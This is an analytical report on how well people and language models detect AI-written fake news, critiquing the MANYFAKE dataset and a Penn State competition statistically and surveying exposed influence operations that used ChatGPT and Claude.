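Language models may well judge persuasiveness differently from people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. One reply in each pair had succeeded and the other had not. Eight models judged the replies one at a time, and they agreed with the original posters with a kappa of only 0.08 to 0.18. Compared with people, the models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. They also agreed with each other much more than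 with people, so a vote among several models would probably not fix the problem.

The same bias may not apply to MANYFAKE, because Reddit arguments differ from news stories and predicting one stranger's reaction is harder than choosing the best of three drafts. If it does, MANYFAKE's selected versions will contain more official-sounding sources than the versions people would have chosen. A builder could test this cheaply by showing people a few hundred sets of three versions and comparing their choices with the model's.

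The simulated refinement is also much more regular than real revision. A person might ask for an expert's view, then a shorter story, then a calmer tone, while MANYFAKE only repeats the same credibility change. If one, two and three rounds were equally likely, about a third of the "iterative" articles had only one revision and would fail a rule requiring at least two.

Having a model play the person would make the process more varied but not necessarily more realistic. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulated users with real people in 5,000 chatbot conversations about writing and 5,000 about coding. On their measure, where 0 means identical behaviour, two groups of real users were 0.02 apart on writing. The closest general-purpose model was 0.47 from real users on writing and 0.25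 on coding. The simulated users missed some things that people do and did others that people rarely do.

The last level differs most from the competition. Wang and colleagues define it as manual editing, but they used fixed rules that remove only leftovers from the generation process. The rules don't fix the odd names and places that entrants corrected by hand. MANYFAKE therefore can't show how human editing affects detection.

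Having people edit all 6,798 articles for ten minutes each would take more than 1,100 hours. Editing 300 would take 50 hours, and keeping the unedited versions would let researchers compare each story before and after editing. For most projects, editing a sample is a better use of effort than building a more elaborate simulation.

### Natural or equal frequencies

MANYFAKE has the same number of articles for each of its six strategies. Three of the six are forms of fact distortion, so half of the articles start with that method.

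| Category | Share of competition stories | Share of MANYFAKE |
|---|---|---|
| False statement expansion | 46% | 17% |
| Direct prompting | 27% | 17% |
| Style imitation | 17% | 17% |
| Fact distortion | 12% | 50% |
| Style adjustment | 24% | About 25% |
| Authority referencing | 20% | About 25% |
| Contextual enhancement | 8% | About 25% |
| Fact injection | 2% | About 25% |
| Iterative refinement | 22% | 50% |
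| Multiple-output selection | 4% | 50% |
| Manual revision | 9% | None |

Giving each strategy an equal share of the stories makes the detection rates for rare strategies more precise. A collection of the same size with the competition's proportions would contain only about 135 stories with injected facts, and the 95% margin of error on their detection rate could be as large as 8 percentage points. With equal shares, there are about 1,700 such stories and the margin is at most 2.4 points.

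The drawback is that an average over the whole collection depends on the builder's choice of proportions. If wᵢ is the share of stories that use starting method i, and dᵢ is the detection rate for those stories, the overall detection rate is

D = Σ wᵢdᵢ

If a detector catches 60% of fact distortions and 90% of everything else, its overall rate is 75% with MANYFAKE's proportions and about 87% with the competition's. We can't expect either rate in an election campaign, for example, because nobody knows how common each method is there. A builder who wants to compare strategies should include equal shares of each and report the detection rate for each separately, so that others can apply their own weights.

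### Adding true articles

MANYFAKE contains only fake news, so a detector that called every article fake would get a perfect score. The collection can be used to measure the detection rate but not the false alarm rate, because that requires true articles. The true articles have to resemble the fake ones in every respect except truth, or a detector can tell the two groups apart by some other difference.

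Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection whose true articles all came from one news agency and whose false ones came from other publishers. A classifier that used only each article's subject label separated the two groups perfectly. Removing the labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles barely lowered the scores of classifiers that used the text, because the articles still differed in house style throughout. When Verma tested these classifiers on a separate collection of political statements, they did little better than chance.

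The 2024 competition had a similar flaw. Wang and colleagues mixed the entrants' stories with 35 real ones from outlets such as *The New York Times* and CNN. All 35 had pictures, but 189 of the 252 false stories didn't, so any story without a picture was false. Software trained on that set would quickly learn to classify stories by whether they had a picture.

Kanaan and colleagues avoided differences of this kind in a second set of texts, which they used to test whether models act on false information. They paired each of 196 false notices with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. MANYFAKE could include a similar comparison if the same models also wrote accurate articles from the 2,000 true claims. The same models must write both the true and false articles because, as Su and colleagues found, detectors can learn to treat machine prose as a sign of truth or falsehood. It also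 helps to record authorship and truth in separate fields, much as Loth and colleagues did with their two sliders.

Some changes that make false articles more credible cannot be applied directly to true ones. Adding an invented expert would make a true article partly false, so the true article would need a real expert with a real quotation. Style adjustment and fact injection are easier to reproduce in true articles, provided someone checks the added facts.

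*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of article in a collection of about 201,000 texts in 78 languages. Models added falsehoods to some news articles and polished, refined or rewrote others without changing the facts. This prevents a detector from treating every sign of machine editing as a sign of falsehood. However, the true stories were based on articles from reputable outlets and the false ones on articles from disreputable outlets, so some of the difference in source that Verma warns about may remain.

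The ratio of true to false articles also affects a classifier's score. In one of Verma's tests, a classifier's F1 score, which combines missed fakes and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.81 on new topics. Restoring the original proportion of fakes raised it to 0.94, so most of the fall came from the change in proportion. The detection rate and false alarm rate don't depend on that proportion, so they are safer to compare across collections.

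### Open or restricted release

Wang and colleagues restricted the competition stories to research use. For MANYFAKE, they warn that people outside research could misuse the articles, which would remain usable even after detectors improve. They also acknowledge that showing which stories detectors miss could help people who write such stories, but argue that developers need to know about these weaknesses. The paper doesn't specify who may use the collection or on what terms.

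Lucas and colleagues published their data and code. The case for openness is stronger for their work than for MANYFAKE, because 58 of their languages have few resources for building detectors, while English, the language of MANYFAKE, already has many collections.

The central claims in much of MANYFAKE were public before the collection existed, and Snopes had already debunked the false ones. The finished articles still carry some risk because someone could post them unchanged. The instructions used to generate them are more dangerous because someone could use them to produce any number of new stories. Most people who want to test a detector don't need the instructions.

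Open release can also ruin a collection as a test, because developers may train later models on the published articles and labels, perhaps without knowing it, and those models could then score well from memory. A builder can instead publish the definitions, the counts and a small sample, give the full texts to researchers who apply, and keep some articles private for future tests.

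## Measuring how well people and models detect each kind of story

In the second half of the Penn State competition, 84 new participants tried to tell the entrants' stories from real news. Each read 18 stories, nine false and nine true, and marked every one as fake or real without using the internet. Nearly all were students, and 62 of them used generative AI at least once a week. The four most accurate won $50 each.

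### People and GPT-4o on the same stories

Wang and colleagues gave the same stories to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. People and GPT-4o both caught about 60% of the false stories, but GPT-4o was 68% better at recognising the true ones. Even if GPT-4o recognised every true story, people recognised only about 60% of them (100/1.68), so people called at least 40% of the true stories fake.

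Someone who tossed a coin for each story would have a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 50%. The participants did only slightly better, with a detection rate of about 60% and a false alarm rate of at least 40%.

The true stories were probably harder to judge than ordinary news. The organisers chose unusual ones so that participants wouldn't already know them, and an unusual true story can sound invented. GPT-4o's training data contained a great deal of news, which Wang and colleagues think explains its high score on true stories. If so, it may have been recalling some events instead of judging how the articles read.

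GPT-4o recognised fewer true stories when it got all 18 together than when it got them one at a time, while its detection of false stories hardly changed.

### How a warning raises false alarms

Wang and colleagues suggest that participants were more suspicious of all 18 stories because they knew some were false. Signal detection theory, a model from the psychology of perception, explains why suspicion alone doesn't make readers better at telling false stories from true ones. Suppose a reader has some doubt about each story and calls it fake when that doubt passes a threshold. False stories raise more doubt on average, but some true ones raise just as much. A warning lowers the threshold, so the reader catches more false stories but also rejects more true ones.

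The model measures how well a reader separates the two groups as

d′ = z(D) − z(F)

Here D is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means no ability to tell true stories from false ones. With D at 60% and F at 40%, d′ is about 0.5. A reader with the same ability but a higher threshold for calling a story false, who rejected 20% of true stories, would catch 37% of the false ones.

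People who come across such stories without a warning may therefore miss far more of them than the participants did. The competition had no unwarned group, so its results can't confirm this. Anyone who trains readers to spot false stories has to measure both rates for the same reason.

### Detection by strategy

Wang and colleagues reported detection rates by strategy for the 189 false stories without pictures. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of stories, so the number that used each strategy can be calculated. The figures for people appear to be majority votes among each story's three readers. If three independent readers are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time, so these figures are slightly higher than individual readers' detection rates.

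The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals from Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the usual margin of error:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of stories and z is 1.96.

| Category | Stories | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 59 | 68% (55–78) | 63% (50–74) | 75% |
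| False statement expansion | 70 | 66% (54–76) | 69% (57–78) | 73% |
| Fact distortion | 17 | 71% (47–87) | 47% (26–69) | 65% |
| Style imitation | 40 | 60% (45–74) | 50% (35–65) | 58% |
| Style adjustment | 48 | 65% (50–77) | 58% (44–71) | 71% |
| Authority referencing | 41 | 63% (48–76) | 63% (48–76) | 66% |
| Contextual enhancement | 11 | 64% (35–85) | 27% (10–57) | 64% |
| Fact injection | 2 or 4 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
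| Iterative refinement | 37 | 65% (49–78) | 57% (41–71) | 70% |
| Multiple-output selection | 9 | 67% (35–88) | 78% (45–94) | 78% |
| Manual revision | 13 | 38% (18–64) | 77% (50–92) | 85% |

GPT-4o caught 3 of the 11 stories with added context (27%). The interval around that rate runs from 10% to 57%, just short of the 59% that GPT-4o caught across all the stories without pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 7 of the same 11, which suggests that any weakness GPT-4o had with these stories was not shared by all models.

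People caught 5 of the 13 manually revised stories (38.46%), while GPT-4o caught 10. Thirteen stories are too few to show that GPT-4o was better than people at catching them, let alone that hand editing fools people but not models. In the most favourable case for GPT-4o, it caught the same five stories as people and five more, so they disagreed on only five. If the two were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same side about 6% of the time.

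No model detected any of the stories with injected facts, but the percentages imply that there were only two or four such stories. Even if there were four, a model that detected none of them could have a true detection rate as high as 49%.

The most striking results are the most likely to be flukes. Wang and colleagues also tested a small Llama model, so four detectors across eleven categories give 44 results. If manual revision made no difference, people would still catch five or fewer of 13 stories about 4% of the time. The equivalent figure for GPT-4o and added context is about 3%. Among 44 results, one or two with probabilities this low would probably appear by chance.

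The evidence that topic matters is somewhat stronger. GPT-4o caught only 7 of the 24 local stories without pictures, while people caught 16. The readers knew the university and the town, and the model's training data probably included little about either. A possible topic effect makes the strategy results harder to interpret. If many of the 11 stories with added context were about local matters, for example, GPT-4o may have missed them because of their topic.

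Pictures made little consistent difference to detection. People detected 9 of the 12 stories with AI-generated pictures (75%) and 33 of the 51 with authentic ones (65%). Wang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but with only 12 stories in the first group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Stories made with minimal instruction

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on 300 political stories from Chen and Shu's work to find out whether human involvement made stories harder to detect. GPT-3.5 had written these stories from simple requests. GPT-4o detected 77% of these GPT-3.5 stories, compared with 60.32% of all 252 competition stories.

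The two sets differ in much more than human involvement. The competition stories covered many topics, came from several models and were written to win a prize. Limiting the comparison to politics removes the difference in topic but leaves only 34 competition stories. GPT-4o detected 22 of them (65%), and the interval of 48% to 79% includes the 77%.

The gap was larger for the other two models. Averaged over all three, detection of political stories fell from about 77% to 57%, so the competition's political stories were probably harder to detect. The cause could be the choice of claims, the model that wrote the stories or the work people did on them. A fairer test would run the same detector on each story's first draft and final version.

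In the competition, GPT-4o detected 63% of the stories produced by direct prompting and 57% of those produced with iterative refinement. That difference is well within the margin of error, and some stories may have been in both groups.

### Newer models on MANYFAKE

MANYFAKE has enough articles to avoid most of these sample-size problems. The figures below are for the half of the collection in which the model revised one draft repeatedly. Each percentage is based on about 565 articles, so the margin of error is at most about 4 percentage points. "Reasoning" is how much working-out Wang and colleagues let a model do before it answered.

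| Starting method or form | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1, no reasoning | GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 10.4% | 73.5% | 67.4% | 82.0% | 91.5% |
| False statement expansion | 29.2% | 86.7% | 87.6% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
| Style imitation | 12.4% | 61.6% | 63.7% | 66.9% | 74.9% |
| Minor misrepresentation | 1.6% | 48.5% | 51.7% | 55.2% | 66.0% |
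| Fact mismatch | 1.8% | 50.1% | 47.3% | 57.5% | 65.8% |
| Contextual fabrication | 1.6% | 59.7% | 56.5% | 66.6% | 78.1% |

With medium reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash detected 91.5% of the directly prompted stories and 94.7% of those that expanded a false statement, but only about 66% of those that changed a detail of a true claim or put the claim in the wrong context. Wang and colleagues describe the first two kinds as fully fabricated, although some of these stories contain accurate background.

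Some of the missed mismatches may contain no false sentence, in which case calling them real would be defensible.

Gemini 3 Flash detected about 77% of the whole collection. If the collection had the same mix of starting methods as the competition, that figure would rise to about 88%, because people in the competition seldom used fact distortion.

More reasoning improved Gemini's results by 3 to 13 points in all six rows of the table, in both halves of the collection. Its smallest gains were on false statement expansion, where it already caught more than 90% of the stories and had little room to improve. Some of its largest gains were on contextual fabrication, which doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning mainly helped with obvious fabrications.

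GPT-5.1 improved in six of the same twelve comparisons and got worse in the other six, and its average fell by about one point. Reasoning improved its detection of minor misrepresentation but reduced its detection of directly prompted stories by about 6 points. Wang and colleagues didn't test why the results were mixed, but a model that can't look anything up might come up with a plausible excuse for a false claim as easily as an objection to it.

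GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both caught fewer stories in the other half of the collection, which used multiple-output selection. This was true for all three forms of fact distortion and at both levels of reasoning, with differences of about 2 to 11 points. Selection may make a distorted story harder to catch, but the two halves also differ in how many times the model revised each story.

Among the credibility changes, injected facts and an adjusted style were harder to detect than invented authorities and added context. This order was similar in both halves of the collection and for both models.

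MANYFAKE's results by topic are less consistent with the competition's. Both models did worst on COVID-19 and public health in MANYFAKE, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did fairly well on that topic in the competition. The competition had only seven stories without pictures on that topic, so MANYFAKE is the better guide.

### False alarms from newer models

MANYFAKE contains no true articles, so Gemini's gains from reasoning may show that it became better at recognising falsehoods, or only that it became more likely to call any story fake.

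Tests on true articles can help distinguish these explanations. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested four models on true articles from GossipCop, a collection of mostly celebrity news. The models judged each article from its text alone.

| Model | True entertainment articles called fake | True hard-news articles called fake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
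| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Very low |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Very low | Very low |

Gemini 3 Flash's low rate makes it less likely that its MANYFAKE scores come from calling nearly everything fake. But Lai used different instructions, and the articles were several years old, so the models may have known about some of the events from training.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, Lai measured both rates on entertainment news. It caught 51.3% of 347 false articles and wrongly flagged 17.5% of 1,421 true ones. How useful such a detector is depends on how common false stories are. If a share b of all stories is false, the share of flagged stories that are really false is

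bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

If half the stories were false, about 75% of those DeepSeek flagged as false would actually be false. If only 5% were false, that share would fall to 13%.

A detector can also label the same article differently from one run to the next. Lai reran DeepSeek on the 249 true entertainment articles it had labeled fake, using the same instructions and a setting meant to keep answers stable, and it labeled 94 of them real. Its overall false alarm rate may not have changed much, because articles it had first labeled real could have switched to fake. But a single run isn't reliable enough for judging an individual article.

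### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-4o caught about 60% of the false stories in the competition but between 1% and 29% of those in MANYFAKE, depending on the strategy. MANYFAKE's larger share of fact distortion explains only a small part of the difference. GPT-4o's average on MANYFAKE was about 10%, and reweighting the starting methods to match their shares in the competition raises it to only about 18%.

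The instructions also differed. In the competition, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for patterns and inconsistencies, give a verdict and explain it, and they took the majority of three answers. For MANYFAKE, they asked for a single digit. Wording can matter a lot, but its effect on a given model is hard to predict. In Lai's experiments, telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news corrected 77 of its 155 false alarms without a measurable loss of detection, while the same instruction corrected only 3 of 33 for GPT-5.2.

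The competition used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and MANYFAKE used the November version. The change of version can't fully explain why GPT-4o did worse on MANYFAKE, because the small Llama 3.1 model, which had the same name and size in both studies, also did worse. It caught 39% of the competition stories and between about 4% and 33% of MANYFAKE's, depending on the strategy.

MANYFAKE's stories may have been harder to detect than the competition's. A newer model wrote most of MANYFAKE's first drafts, and many began with real claims from a fact-checking site, while competition entrants could invent something as unlikely as a discovery of how dinosaurs sounded. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored below 25% on every part of MANYFAKE, so GPT-4o wasn't unusual among models of its time.

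Llama's results suggest that thresholds also mattered. It did much worse than GPT-4o in the competition but better in 11 of 12 comparisons on MANYFAKE. It seems unlikely that such a small model was better at telling fake stories from true ones. It may have had a lower threshold for labelling a story fake, but we can't check this without its false alarm rate on similar true articles. Running both models with the same instructions on both collections, along with matching true stories, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

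The conflict over added context is easier to resolve. GPT-4o seldom caught stories with added context in the competition, but newer models caught them fairly easily in MANYFAKE. The MANYFAKE result deserves more weight because it is based on about 1,700 articles and holds for two models, while the competition result depends on 11 stories and one model. However, the MANYFAKE result applies only to context that a small model added.

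### Detectors that can look things up

None of these detectors could search the web. Searching would probably help most with recent events and obscure names.

Huang and colleagues built their web-searching checker on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found support for about 96% of the claims in accurate source articles and 25% to 83% of those in the misleading rewrites.

Nearly all the people, institutions and attributions in the source articles matched real ones, compared with 21% to 72% in the misleading rewrites. In the group of rewrites with the best-supported claims, 83% of claims were supported, but only 70% of names and attributions matched real ones. Checking names could therefore catch some articles whose claims are mostly supported.

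These figures are for individual claims and names, and a detector still needs a rule for using them to classify the whole article. Suppose each article makes ten claims, and the checker has a 96% chance of finding support for each claim in a true article and an 80% chance in a subtle rewrite, independently of the other claims.

| Rule | True articles flagged | Subtle rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|
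| Flag any article with at least one unsupported claim | 34% | 89% |
| Flag any article with at least two unsupported claims | 6% | 62% |

The stricter rule reduces false alarms but misses more than a third of the rewrites. Separating claims that the evidence contradicts from claims with no evidence either way would probably help, since honest articles also contain details that nobody has published elsewhere.

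Checking an article by searching also cost about 12 times as much as generating it on average, and 169 times as much for the cheapest model. An organisation with many articles might run a cheap detector first and use search to check only those it flags, but it would then never check the false stories that the detector missed.

No one appears to have published MANYFAKE results for a detector that searches the web, or for the strongest models from late 2026. Detectors could therefore probably score higher now than the published results, especially on false claims that a quick search would disprove.

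### Detecting machine authorship is a different task

In an early experiment, Spitale and colleagues (2023) asked 697 people to judge whether tweets were true and whether GPT-3 or a real Twitter user had written them. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025), participants couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users, but they recognised 92% of the false human tweets and 89% of GPT-3's false ones.

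In their experiments, Williams and colleagues asked participants only whether a person or a model had written each text. They showed 2,340 people in the UK short texts for an invented election disinformation campaign, half written by people and half by one of 13 models. For nine of the models, participants judged the model's texts to be human more than half the time, with a high of 62% for Llama 3. Participants already knew the content was fictional, so the study can't show how many would have believed it.

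Models have become much better at detecting machine-written text. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, tested 15 models on 1,000 human texts and 15,000 machine-written ones. GPT-4o and others of its generation missed 48% of the texts written by 2026 models and wrongly flagged 36.5% of the human ones. The 2026 models missed 13.4% and wrongly flagged 3.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an overall accuracy of 99.2%.

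Specialised tools can be even more accurate. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two commercial tools, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human and 200 machine-written texts, and neither made an error. With only 200 texts of each kind, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The human texts also came from a well-known public test collection, which the companies may have used to develop their tools.

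These tests used text that models had written without human editing, so they don't show how well the same detectors would do on a story that a person had partly rewritten.

A tool that recognised all machine writing would flag every story in MANYFAKE, so it would appear to detect fake news perfectly even though it only checked whether a machine wrote the text.

A detector of falsity can also mistake machine-written prose for a sign that a story is false. Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 true entertainment articles in the style of hard news, and the share that GPT-5.2 labelled fake rose from 22% to 32%. The label changed from real to fake for seven articles and from fake to real for two. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of bias against machine-written text. A larger test could compare the machine rewrites with human rewrites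 in the same style.

Specific details may mislead detectors about whether a person wrote a story and whether it is true, since machine-written and false stories can also be specific. In Yuan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mentioned specific details or evidence more often when it misclassified machine text as human writing than when it classified machine text correctly. It had also often mentioned details when it misclassified false competition stories as real.

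Digital signatures have the same limitation as authorship detection. A publisher can attach a signed record of where a text came from, but Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) point out in *Industrialized Deception* that this record proves who signed the text, not that the text is accurate. If an article about the Little Marrow ducks were signed, readers could be sure who published it but would still have to check whether the ducks queue.

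## What exposed influence operations used language models for

Exposed influence operations show what people with a political or commercial purpose ask a model to do, whereas the Penn State entrants wrote their stories for a prize and the MANYFAKE articles followed a fixed plan. Outside researchers can collect almost everything an operation published but rarely see the prompts its operators typed. Chatbot companies can read the prompts, but only those sent to their own models.

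### DCWeekly before and after September 2023

DCWeekly, the Russian-linked news site, is the best-measured case. Before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, Wack and colleagues had downloaded a nearly complete record of its posts. They analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November, about 94 a day. The site switched from copying articles to rewriting them on or about 20 September.

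The abrupt change in wording and a few leaks were signs that the operators had started using a language model. An article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views might not be those of Fox News, the apparent source. This is strong evidence that a model wrote the article but weaker evidence of which model, because language models often misidentify themselves. Other leaks contained the operators' instructions, such as one to use a "cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians".

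After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues left the two months before it out of the baseline because output had dropped sharply then, and including them would have made the increase look larger. They can't rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring people.

To measure breadth, they used software that estimates how much of each article belongs to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

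H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0. With natural logarithms, an article that is 92% about one topic and 8% about another scores about 0.28, and one split 83% to 17% scores about 0.46. DCWeekly's average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose with all the other numbers of topics the researchers tried.

This is weaker evidence of wider coverage than it seems, because averaging the scores of individual articles shows how much each article mixed topics. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score 0. The evidence that the subject matter shifted is stronger. A separate classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. Its average score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. But the site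 also changed its main sources from The Gateway Pundit and RT to Fox News and Russian state media, which could explain much of that shift.

Wack and colleagues then tested whether the rewritten articles were as persuasive as the copied ones. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and used them in a survey of 880 US adults. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods. The difference was 1.2% of the scale, with a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, calculated from the published p-value.

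The survey doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because the older articles were near-copies of work by other outlets' writers and the newer ones came from different sources. It is still good evidence that the switch as a whole did little to reduce the site's persuasiveness, at least for these twenty articles. The error margins account for differences between respondents but not for which ten articles the researchers happened to draw from each period.

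The three layers only partly describe this practice. The operators started from an existing article and asked for a slant, but the rewrites that the researchers could match to an original kept its facts, so many probably didn't involve fact distortion. The operators asked for the cynical tone in the first draft, so it doesn't count as style adjustment. We don't know whether anyone revised the drafts, although a person who publishes the model's notes along with the article probably hasn't read it closely.

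The leaks also show that a model scored possible source articles for importance. A Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax authority, for example, scored 75. This resembles multiple-output selection, but the choice was between sources, before any draft existed.

The model may have contributed little to DCWeekly's most successful falsehoods. The site helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that claimed President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues don't report that a model wrote these stories. They think the rewritten articles mainly served to make the site look like a genuine news outlet.

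### A false research institute

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to people in Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the users mainly had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claimed to be based in Israel. They also generated replies to Substack users, German-language posts criticising Ukraine and the EU, logos for a dozen Telegram channels, and Russian-language summaries of the channels' posts.

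The institute's website was a more elaborate deception than the posts, and OpenAI's models wrote none of its articles or country reports. Of 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site also had a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. One article was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language, because it called a German government "the Svetofor coalition", and "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

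The institute's website listed well-known scholars, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, as its experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the list included at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The website also claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings in an unsigned statement that didn't address UNICEF's denial.

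One copied article about migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. After OpenAI pointed this out, Fortune (2026) found that the website had changed the credit to one of the real authors. The false credit fits the definition of authority referencing because someone invented the attribution, even though the article was genuine. Nothing indicates that a model was involved.

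OpenAI doesn't give the requests behind the promotional posts, so their starting method is unknown. The operators asked ChatGPT to hide linguistic signs that they were Russian, but it's also unclear whether this was style adjustment.

OpenAI's evidence shows that the operation used ChatGPT to promote an institute that people had built by other means. The summary introducing the Council's article goes further than this evidence, describing the operation as using ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and index.

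### Reports to superiors, forged documents and false journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation.

The Russian operators worked on Latin America, where they mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. They used ChatGPT mostly to report on their work to unidentified superiors and less often to generate fake material, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to translate and edit, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026).

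The fake material included supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that some of it circulated online and that at least some of the operation's false claims led to fact-checks and official denials. If the operators supplied the claim that a forged document was meant to support, they started with false statement expansion. The forgery relies on the authority of its supposed author from the first draft, so this isn't a credibility change.

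The operators also ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They controlled it through an invented person, "Mia Clark", and recruited local people, who interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI found no sign that these employees knew they were working for Russians. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the employees appear to have produced most of the centre's original content.

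The operators relied on people for writing that a model could have produced much more cheaply. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but using people has obvious advantages. A local researcher can meet experts in person, and one who believes in the work can defend it sincerely if questioned.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT much more for publishable text. They invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and used the model to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of comments in English and Persian and to write internal reports.

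The polishing may have changed only the style. An opinion article about the war between the US and Iran may contain no checkable falsehood, in which case the only certain deception is about who wrote it. The published accounts also don't show whether a person or a model wrote the first drafts.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University, one of the researchers who studied DCWeekly, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut, but that it was more valuable to the Iranians because it gave them English that legitimate outlets would publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to write at that level a few years earlier.

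### Two campaigns about American technology

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two operations that probably originated in China. Both used the model mostly for short comments and images.

In the campaign OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", the operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds. They had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips about data centres raising household electricity bills, and posted them on X with links to real news stories. In "Tech and Tariffs", they generated comments and cartoons that criticised US tariffs and accused the US of seeking technological dominance. They asked for the cartoons to include President Trump and leave out China's leader.

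Both groups also used ChatGPT to edit work reports. The "Data Center Bandwagon" operators had it tidy lists of usernames and asked it for code to manage accounts on several platforms. The "Tech and Tariffs" operators asked it to outline a system for monitoring public opinion. ChatGPT gave them general advice about storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

The starting methods don't fit the comments about electricity well. The people running the operation based some comic strips on a regional newspaper's reporting about the prices a power grid operator pays to secure future supply. A comment that only repeats an accurate or arguable claim about prices isn't a false story, but it is deceptive because a person paid to influence Americans is pretending to be an American.

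Generating comments in batches counts as multiple-output selection only if someone compares the alternatives and keeps only some of them. An operator who wants a crowd of apparent supporters has a good reason to post every comment.

### Cases that show drafting and review

Few published cases show how a draft changed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes one that does, a Russian-linked operation in Africa. The operation's user had ChatGPT write long articles about African politics, and sometimes entered edits and detailed feedback in Russian that the user attributed to a manager. If an article went through at least two such rounds, this was iterative refinement, with one person judging the draft and another typing the requests.

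OpenAI could also compare its model's output with the published article, which a coder would need to do to identify manual revision. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, someone had deleted punctuation and garbled the text. A reader without the original output would probably have mistaken this for careless typing.

The same report describes an operation about an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its members used ChatGPT to translate supportive articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish and to generate comments to post beneath them. They also used it to translate a Russian-speaking member's instructions for a colleague in Pakistan.

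*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that Anthropic, its developer, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In Kenya, one person supplied topics, talking points and hashtags, and had Claude turn them into sets of exactly 50 posts. Most praised a government minister or claimed that the opposition was falling apart. In some sessions, the person asked Claude to make existing drafts sound more natural, which counts as style adjustment if the drafts were false. The person had decided on the political message before using Claude. They also used the same routine to advertise shops.

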